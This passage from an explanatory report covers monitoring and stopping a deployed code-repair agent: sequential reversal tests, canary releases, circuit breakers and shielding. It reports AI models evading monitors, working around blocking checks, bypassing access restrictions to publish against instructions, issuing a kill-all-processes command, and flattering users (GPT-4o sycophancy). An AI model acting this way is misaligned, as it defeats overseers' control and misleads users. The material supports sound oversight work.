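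A shadow agent's actions must have no real effects, so something has to stand in for the systems it acts on. OpenAI's replay, which is close to a shadow run, used a language model to simulate tool responses. When a judge was given a genuine record and a replayed one and had to pick the genuine one, it picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected of a perfect simulation. The repair agent can work in a copy of the customer's repository, which is more faithful than a simulation, but nobody will use its repairs, so one that would have broken something a week later will look like a success.

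A canary release exposes the agent to those consequences on a small scale. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, lists three requirements: a way to give the change to a subset of users, a way to judge whether the change is good, and a release process that acts on that judgement. The users who keep the old version are the control group. The company should choose the canary tickets at random, because giving the new agent only the friendliest customers would bias the comparison in its favour.

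Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes the canary phase as a check for catastrophic failures, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, that lasts from a few hours to a day. Subtler comparisons have to wait for larger stages. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That estimate is for ordinary software, where many faults show up immediately, while a bad repair can take longer to surface.

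### Late outcomes and early signals

The company cares most about outcomes, but they arrive last.

| Measure | When the company has it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals, where a customer undoes a repair | Days or weeks later | Customers overlook some faults |
| Reviewers' verdicts on a random sample | A day or two later | The sample is small |
| Human overrides, where a programmer rejects a repair before using it | Hours later | The rate also falls when people stop checking |
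| Action frequencies, such as how often the agent edits test files | Minutes later | A better agent also acts differently |
| Input shift, such as longer tickets or new languages | Immediately | Many shifts do no harm |

Input shift is the easiest signal to measure but the hardest to interpret. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network to read clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on corrupted ones. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently raise its error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points. Moving the digits within the image did, although this looks like the mildest change to a person. A monitor that flagged every unusual input would have treated all three changes alike.

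Developers of language models can also monitor what the agent writes while it reasons. OpenAI does this for all of Astra's live tool use. But it reports that Astra's reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. A monitor that checks only actions should still catch highly destructive ones, but it can't easily distinguish deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake.

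Early signals are therefore better for deciding what to inspect than for deciding whether the agent has got worse. The company uses reversals to judge that, and it should count each ticket after the same waiting period, whatever the outcome. Suppose most reversals happen within three days. If the company records reversals immediately but waits three days to record successes, the first results will all be reversals, and even an agent that works well will look terrible.

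### Why daily significance tests raise false alarms

Suppose 2% of repairs are normally reversed, and each day the company tests whether that day's rate was higher. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Staff who repeatedly investigate false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

Pooling all the tickets so far makes false alarms build up more slowly, because tomorrow's result shares most of its data with today's, but the company is still certain to get one if it keeps checking for long enough. An ordinary significance test controls the false-alarm rate at one sample size chosen in advance, and the company is in effect choosing the sample size at which the result looks worst.

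Podkopaev and Ramdas show this with simulated yes-or-no data whose true average never changes. When they computed an ordinary 90% lower bound once, it was wrong in about 10% of runs. When they recomputed it as data arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs. Dividing the permitted 10% error rate among the checks, as the company can do for planned release tests, keeps the chance of any error within that limit. In their simulations, though, this gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous checking.

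### A test that allows constant checking

Suppose the company considers the agent to be failing if 4% of its repairs are reversed instead of 2%. A sequential test keeps a running total that measures how much better the 4% rate explains the results so far than the 2% rate does. The total is the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the results at 4% divided by their probability at 2%. It starts at zero, and each ticket changes it:

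reversal: ln(0.04 / 0.02) = +0.693

success: ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.0206

The company raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.605, the natural logarithm of 100. Seven reversals in quick succession would trigger it.

A betting analogy helps explain why this works. A gambler starts with $1 and, for every ticket, bets that the agent is failing. A reversal doubles her money, and a success costs her about 2% of it. At the normal rate the bet is fair, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96 / 0.98) = 1. By *Ville's inequality*, when bets are fair or unfavourable, the chance that her money ever reaches 1/α times the starting sum is at most α (*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, 2026). So the chance that she ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, however long she plays and however often anyone checks.

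*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) calls this kind of evidence an *e-process* and warns that a valid one can still have no power to detect anything. The company's bet has power because it matches the failure the company fears. If the size of the failure is unknown, the gambler can vary her stake from ticket to ticket, as in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025). The guarantee holds as long as each stake depends only on earlier results.

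When the agent really is failing, the total rises on average by:

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 ≈ 0.00793 per ticket

It therefore takes about 4.605 / 0.00793 = 581 tickets to reach the alarm. The exact average is up to 87 tickets higher, because the last reversal usually carries the total past the line. The same calculation gives the delay for other reversal rates:

| True reversal rate | Average tickets to an alarm | At 250 tickets a day | At 5,000 tickets a day |
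|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5,800 | 23 days | 28 hours |
| 4% | 581 | 2.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10% | 91 | 9 hours | 26 minutes |

A canary release thus detects a fivefold rise within a day but could run for weeks without detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a more general method also has a shorter expected detection delay when the harm is larger.

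The table makes full traffic look safer than it is because it leaves out the wait for outcomes. With a three-day wait, an agent that fails from its first day handles about 1,300 tickets before the alarm in a canary release and about 15,600 at full traffic. This leads to about 27 extra reversals in the canary release and 310 at full traffic. The alarm requires just as much evidence in a canary release, but the agent does less damage while the company waits for it.

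### Failures that start later

This test works best if the agent is bad from the start, because the total falls by about 0.0063 per ticket while the agent performs well. After 20 such days at 250 tickets a day, the total is near −32. If the agent then starts to fail, the total takes about 4,600 tickets, or 18 days, to reach the alarm threshold.

The remedy is to start a new test at every ticket and raise an alarm when any test crosses its threshold. The company can do this by resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. Starting new tests indefinitely weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classic result that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations, where δ is the error allowed in each test. At δ = 1%, the guaranteed average is only 100 tickets. The actual average here is about 15,000 tickets by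 a standard approximation, which is still only three days at full traffic.

The company should therefore use a higher threshold for permanent monitoring. If it wants at least 500,000 tickets between false alarms on average, which is 100 days at full traffic, the threshold is ln(500,000), or 13.1. Detecting a rise to 4% then takes about 1,650 tickets, or 8 hours at full traffic plus the wait for outcomes.

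### When the normal rate is uncertain

The test also assumes that the company knows the normal reversal rate. If the true rate for a healthy agent is 2.5%, the bet slightly favours the gambler, and the original test's limit on the chance of a false alarm rises from 1% to about 15%. Clustering also makes false alarms more likely. If one customer reverses ten repairs at once because its own policy changed, those ten results are hardly independent, and the company could count them as one.

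During the canary release, the company can use the control group to avoid the first problem. The new agent handles 5% of the tickets, so it should account for 5% of all reversals if it is as good as the incumbent, and about 9.5% if its reversal rate is twice as high. The company can run the same kind of test on this share, counting only reversals. At the rates in the example, an alarm then takes about 2.5 days instead of 2.3, but a holiday or a faulty software library that raises both agents' reversal rates equally no longer sets one off. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a related method for models that predict loan risk, conditioning on each month's count so that a general rise or fall in risk doesn't affect the monitor.

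At full traffic there is no control group, and the company needs a baseline from somewhere else. Podkopaev and Ramdas take it from held-out data. Before deployment, they compute an upper bound on the model's error rate from a held-out sample. In live use they keep updating a lower bound on its average error rate so far, built so that it stays valid however often anyone looks. They raise an alarm when

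lower bound on live error > upper bound on held-out error + tolerated increase

If the bounds have error rates of δ_S and δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The method assumes that the error measure has fixed limits and that the live results are independent, but it assumes nothing about how the data change.

In their experiments, the method separated harmful changes from harmless ones reasonably well. Besides the corrupted digits, they tested a network that gives each photo a set of possible labels, meant to include the right one 90% of the time. They added three levels of fog to the photos and tolerated a drop of 5 percentage points. Only the densest fog was consistently harmful enough to cause an alarm.

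With 150 independent test tasks and a δ_S of 2.5%, Hoeffding's inequality puts the repair company's upper bound 11 points above the measured error rate, so the agent could get much worse without triggering an alarm. The company would do better to set a fixed limit, which the method also allows. The live error rate is an average over the whole deployment, so it responds slowly to change. If the reversal rate doubles from 2% to 4% after 100 good days, the average needs another 100 days to reach 3%. Restarting the test avoids this delay but has the drawback described above.

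The method also needs true outcomes, which are scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends it by using another model to judge the unchecked cases and correcting that model's bias with the checked ones. Suppose an automatic judge finds faults in 5% of the repairs that reviewers haven't seen. Among the repairs they have seen, the judge finds faults in 4% and the reviewers find faults in 6%. The estimate is then 5 + (6 − 4) = 7%. A poor judge doesn't bias this estimate but does make it noisier, so the method also uses past data to set the judge's weight.

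They checked one case and left 15 to the judge at each time step:

| Experiment | Error passes the tolerated level | Alarm using checked cases only | Alarm using the judge as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The judge shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first experiment and an eighth in the second. A method that used no checked cases never raised an alarm on the images. Better judges shortened the delay more. On the language task, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with a small open model.

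These gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a total error of 25%, far more than the company's 1%. A stricter limit would delay every alarm in the table. The company can still have a judge examine every repair on the day the agent makes it, with reviewers checking one in sixteen. At full traffic, reviewers would check over 300 repairs a day, so the company may prefer fewer reviews and a slower alarm.

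## Circuit breakers that stop a deployed policy

When the reversal test crosses its threshold, it raises an alarm, but the repair agent keeps working on customers' tickets until a person or a program takes it out of service. A circuit breaker takes the agent out of service and passes its work to a fallback. The company has to build the breaker before the canary release, because a failure leaves little time to design one.

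### Electricity, stock markets and software

An electrical circuit breaker cuts off a current too large for the equipment to carry safely. Unlike a fuse, which works only once, it can be reset and reused. Many household breakers have a metal strip that bends as it heats up and trips the breaker if a moderate overload lasts too long, and an electromagnet that trips it at once if the current is very large.

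American stock exchanges adopted the term "circuit breaker" after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost almost 23% of its value. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, recounts the history in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt* (1998). From 1988, a steep enough fall halted all trading for an hour or two so that investors could assess the situation. Nobody trades during a halt, so these breakers have no fallback.

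In software, a circuit breaker wraps the calls that one program makes to another. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on software design, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making the pattern popular. If a payment service hangs, the programs that call it sit waiting for replies, and the waiting can use up the resources of one system after another. The breaker has three states, named after electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed:

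- **Closed:** Calls go through. The breaker counts failures and opens when they reach a threshold.
- **Open:** The breaker rejects every call at once, without contacting the service.
- **Half-open:** After a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through. It closes if the call succeeds and starts another waiting period if the call fails.

In the article's simplest example, the breaker opens after five timeouts in a row, and any success resets the count to zero. More elaborate versions use a failure rate or set different thresholds for different errors. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker counts failures within a set period, and the waiting period gives the system time to recover.

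A learned policy needs a different kind of circuit breaker from a server. Its failures can be harder to detect than a hanging server, because a bad repair may look like a good one until a customer undoes it. Waiting doesn't help, because a policy with frozen weights doesn't change. One successful trial call is almost no evidence that the policy works, since an agent with a 4% reversal rate would pass it 96% of the time.

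The term has yet another meaning in research on language models. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) presents a training method that changes a model's internal representations of harmful content so that the model can't easily continue a harmful answer. It compares this method with a probe that halts the answer when it detects such representations. The probe is closer to the breakers in this section, because the training method changes the policy itself and doesn't take it out of service or hand its work to anything else.

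### The parts of a breaker

The repair company writes down its choices before the canary release:

| Part | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Trip condition | The reversal test crosses its threshold, or a reviewer confirms that the agent deleted customer data |
| Sensor | A server that reads reversals from customers' version histories and that the agent can't reach |
| Authority to stop | The breaker itself, or any operator on duty |
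| Fallback | The incumbent, and human programmers if the incumbent fails too |
| Conditions for reset | A known cause, a new release test if the agent has changed, and another canary release |

The trip condition has a slow part and a fast part, like the household breaker. The slow part uses a statistical test to judge reversals, which build up gradually. The fast part responds to single events such as a deleted database, which is enough to justify a stop. When an automatic detector only suspects a deletion, it should pause that run and call a reviewer rather than withdraw the agent. If the detector wrongly flags one run in 10,000, automatic withdrawal would shut the agent down every two days at full traffic.

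The sensor must keep working when the system it monitors fails. For this reason, the relays that detect faults in high-voltage networks typically have a separate power source, such as a battery, and the company's sensor runs on its own server. If the sensor's data stop arriving, the breaker should trip after a few hours, because a broken sensor and a day without reversals look the same.

Stopping a deployed policy should be easier than restarting it. Any operator on duty can trip the company's breaker without asking permission, but only the people who decide on releases can reset it. Developers shouldn't be able to keep the agent running through an alarm, just as most electrical breakers will trip even if someone holds the lever in the "on" position. The agent plays no part in the decision to stop, unlike the proposed system that checks its own plan against a held-out goal and shuts itself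 down.

### Stopping an action, a run or the whole policy

Withdrawing the agent is the most drastic stop available. The company can also block a single action or pause a single run.

| What the breaker stops | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Block a command that deletes files outside the working copy | Harm that results from a series of permitted actions |
| One run | Pause work on a ticket when the agent appears to be working around a restriction | Faults that only show up across many tickets |
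| The whole policy | Send all tickets to the incumbent after a reversal alarm | A single harmful act before enough evidence has built up |

*Shielding* is one method of blocking single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an algorithm that builds a shield from rules about what may happen and in what order. For the repair agent, one rule might be never to merge a change before the tests have run. The shield depends only on the rules, the policy's observed behaviour and a simplified model of the environment, so it doesn't require knowledge of how the policy works. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that a shield should interfere as little as possible, overriding an action only when the system would otherwise be certain to break a rule.

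The *Simplex architecture*, a design from control engineering, makes a similar decision at each moment but hands control to another controller. A complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, well-understood one is on standby. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. The monitor can switch back once the system is safe again.

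Both methods need a model of what is dangerous. The 2017 paper calls this the main drawback of shielding and argues that it is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the situation. The repair company can easily write a rule against deleting files outside the working copy, but it can't write one against subtly wrong repairs, because every edit in such a repair is a permitted action. Only the reversal rate will reveal those repairs, and the remedy is to withdraw the policy.

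In most of the 2017 experiments, shielding during training also helped the agents learn. But an agent trained this way may rely on its shield, so the company should run the release test with the same shield the agent will have in live use. The company should also count how often the shield intervenes. A sharp rise means the policy is attempting more forbidden actions, even though none of them reaches a customer.

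Rules about single actions are less reliable for agents that work for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, but the model worked around the check. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result. The company responded with a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it.

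### The cost of delay

The reversal test needs about 581 tickets on average to detect a reversal rate of 4%, and the wait for outcomes comes on top of that. The previous section assumed three days. Suppose the company has since cut the wait to two:

reversals before the stop = reversal rate × (tickets needed for the alarm + tickets per day × days of delay)

| | Canary release | Full traffic |
|---|---|---|
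| Tickets per day | 250 | 5,000 |
| Tickets needed for the alarm | 581 | 581 |
| Tickets handled during the two-day wait | 500 | 10,000 |
| Total tickets before the stop | 1,081 | 10,581 |
| Reversals at a rate of 4% | 43 | 423 |

A healthy agent would have caused half of these reversals anyway, so the failure added about 22 in the canary release and 212 at full traffic.

At full traffic, the wait for outcomes accounts for 400 of the 423 reversals. A test that needed half as much evidence would prevent about 12 reversals, while learning of outcomes one day sooner would prevent 200. In the canary release, gathering evidence and waiting for outcomes account for similar numbers of reversals, 23 and 20.

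A slow response adds to the delay. If the alarm goes off at midnight and nobody responds until 8 a.m., the agent handles another 1,667 tickets at full traffic, which leads to 67 more reversals. In a canary release, the same delay leads to about three. The company could therefore let the day shift respond to canary alarms, but at full traffic the breaker should trip automatically.

### False trips

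A false trip is also harmful. If the new agent solves 64% of tickets and the incumbent solves 55%, each day on the incumbent leaves 450 more tickets unsolved at full traffic, or about 22 in a canary release.

The company can make false trips rarer by raising the alarm threshold. The stricter threshold for permanent monitoring requires about 1,650 tickets of evidence instead of 581. The additional tickets lead to 43 more reversals at either level of traffic, which raises the total from 423 to 466 at full traffic but doubles it from 43 to 86 in the canary release. The company should therefore use a sensitive breaker in the canary release, where false trips do little harm and waiting for more evidence adds proportionally more reversals, and a stricter one at full traffic.

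The stock exchanges' breakers show how a sensible threshold can become a bad one. In 1988, the exchanges set the first halt at a fall of 250 points, about 12% of the Dow Jones index. By January 1997, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 3.7% of the index, as Levitt points out. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points, but this was still a much smaller percentage than in 1988.

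The breakers tripped for the first time on 27 October 1997, after the index had fallen by 4.54%. Trading stopped for half an hour. When it resumed, prices fell quickly to the second threshold, at 550 points, and the markets closed 30 minutes early. The SEC staff report *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) concluded that the first threshold was too low. The index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.

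The second breaker may have accelerated the decline in the last 24 minutes, because investors who feared an early close had a reason to sell while they still could. The SEC staff found only mixed evidence that the first breaker had such a "magnet effect". Still, people who know where a threshold is may change their behaviour as they get close to it. If the repair company's developers can see that three more reversals will end their release, they may be tempted to talk customers out of reversing anything.

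The exchanges later switched to percentages, and they now recalculate the thresholds daily. The repair company should also use rates. A limit of 150 reversals a day would allow a 3% rate at 5,000 tickets a day, but if traffic grew to 8,000, even a healthy agent would average 160. But the company shouldn't keep recalculating the normal rate from recent tickets. If the agent got slightly worse every month, each month's results would become the standard for the next.

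### Knight Capital and the unsafe fallback

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because the system that sent its orders to the stock market had no working circuit breaker. The system was conventional software, not a learned policy, but it lacked parts that any breaker needs. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the details, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

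In late July, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was originally designed to stop when these had filled the customer's order. A change in 2005 disabled this limit, and nobody had tested the function since. On 1 August, new orders accidentally activated it. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

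Knight had several sensors, but none could stop the system. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal program sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing linked this limit to the flow of orders. If the unwanted positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million within about a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and its figures were late and inaccurate because trading was heavy.

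Knight's staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the cause while the orders kept going out, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the signal that activated the old function, so those servers began to fail in the same way. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares that it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

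The rollback failed because it restored the old program but not the old orders. The repair company could make a similar mistake. After a few months at full traffic, customers' repositories will contain unfinished work by the new agent and perhaps tools that the incumbent has never used, so the incumbent may fail even if it was safe before the new agent was deployed.

The company can guard against this by permanently leaving 5% of tickets with the incumbent. If the incumbent can no longer handle its tickets adequately, the company finds out before it needs the fallback. These tickets also provide a control group for the reversal test at full traffic. However, 250 customers a day get the weaker agent, which leaves about 22 more tickets unsolved each day at the solve rates above.

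Some systems can't safely stop. If a breaker cuts off the controller of a cooling plant and leaves the pumps off, the plant overheats. The fallback might be a thermostat rule that wastes energy but keeps the temperature within limits. Operators should practise switching to it while the main controller is working normally.

### Sensors the policy can influence

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what its evaluations had found before the launch:

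| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI launched the GPT‑4o update because of positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The old version was fully back about four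 days after the rollout finished. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The fallback worked, but slowly. The user trial, in effect a canary release, had a more basic fault. One of its measures was how often users gave answers a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the update had also added these ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained partly to earn approval is likely to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial had little chance of detecting this failure, and a circuit breaker based on the ratings would not have tripped.

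A policy can also influence a sensor without training on it. The repair agent writes a message to the customer with every repair. Suppose its reversal rate would be 4% if customers checked as carefully as usual, but its confident messages lead half of those who would have found a fault to miss it. The company then sees the normal rate of 2%, so its test is no more likely to raise an alarm than with a healthy agent. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

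The company's best protection is a second sensor that the agent's messages can't affect. Reviewers can examine a random sample of repairs without seeing what the agent wrote to the customer. If they find more faults while the reversal rate stays the same, customers are probably missing the faults. The company should also keep the review results out of the training reward, because otherwise the agent may learn to produce repairs that look good to reviewers.

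### Harm that a stop can't undo

When the breaker trips at full traffic, about 10,000 recent repairs are already in customers' code, and the company doesn't yet know how they turned out. At a reversal rate of 4%, about 400 of them are bad enough for customers to undo. These are most of the 423 reversals calculated earlier, but many of the faults may not have caused any trouble yet. Redirecting new tickets doesn't address these faults, so the company should also warn the affected customers and have reviewers check the riskiest repairs first.

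Other actions cannot be undone. OpenAI describes a model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

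A faster breaker would have helped only if it had stopped the model during that hour, before publication. The repair company should therefore delay any action that it can't reverse. The agent can put files in a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them, and a person can approve anything before it leaves the company's systems. Delays and approvals slow the agent, so the company should impose them only on the few kinds of action that need them.

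### Pausing and restoring a long-running model

After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company had been monitoring a limited deployment and found behaviour its existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how long it took to decide on the pause or how long the pause lasted.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, added the monitor that reviews whole runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When the monitor pauses a run, it alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but the user deciding whether to resume is someone who wants the task finished. For serious alarms, the repair company would do better to leave that decision to a reviewer.

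OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One of these was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on the machine it was using, which timed out before it ran. Calling this low severity seems generous, since a similar command might succeed another time.

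The replay also tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had prompted them. Under the protocol, this was a validation result, because OpenAI had already learned from those failures. It was good evidence that the safeguards would catch known problems, but weaker evidence about new ones. To guard against new problems, OpenAI restored only limited access and continued to monitor it. In July 2026, several weeks after access resumed, the company reported no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. Their first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

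How the repair company resets the breaker depends on why it tripped. If the cause was in the agent and the developers have changed the agent, the changed version is a new candidate and needs a new release test on new tasks. If the cause was elsewhere, such as a faulty software library that has since been fixed, the same agent can return through a canary release, which serves as the half-open state but uses hundreds of trial tickets.

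The company can run the reversal test in the other direction to decide when to end the trial. Each success adds 0.0206 to the total and each reversal subtracts 0.693. The company returns the agent to full traffic when the total reaches 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. An agent whose reversal rate is still 4% has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 3.0. A healthy agent needs about 470 tickets on average, which takes two days at 250 tickets a day, plus the two-day wait for outcomes.

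A simpler rule with the same 5% risk would require 74 tickets in a row without a reversal. But a healthy agent has only a 22% chance of doing this on the first attempt, so the company would often keep a good agent out of service.

### Where incident data may go

Each incident gives the company tickets with examples of failures that its tests missed. The company may use these tickets for training or validation, but must never add them to the current test set, even to make it more realistic, because that would bias the result.

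Suppose the withdrawn agent and its replacement would each solve 55% of ordinary tickets. The company takes 30 tickets that the withdrawn agent failed and adds them to a test set of 150 tasks. The withdrawn agent solved none of these 30, so its score drops from 55% to 46%. The replacement solves 55% of them, if they are otherwise typical, so its score stays at 55%. The replacement now appears 9 points better, although the two agents are equally good. If the developers have also trained the replacement on the 30 tickets and it solves them all, its score rises to 62.5%.

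The company should split incidents between training and validation by repository, as it does with other tasks, and keep some examples of each new failure for validation. OpenAI reports that improvements on its incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in deployment, though it gives no figures.

Knight had responded to an earlier incident too narrowly. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it didn't consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders that came from other systems or had other causes. The repair company should likewise write validation tasks that cover variations of the failure. If the agent deleted a database while fixing a Python project, some of the new tasks should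 involve other languages and other kinds of stored data.

A future test set can still cover the new kind of failure. The test tier's maintainers can draw a random sample of tickets from after the incident, without showing them to the developers, and the failure will appear about as often as in real use. If it is too rare to appear in the sample, they can write tasks for it and report those results separately from the solve rate.

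An incident can also spoil the company's existing test tasks. If it happened in a repository in the current test set, the developers will have studied that codebase to find the cause. The company then has to remove all 25 of the repository's tasks, which leaves only five repositories for the next release test.
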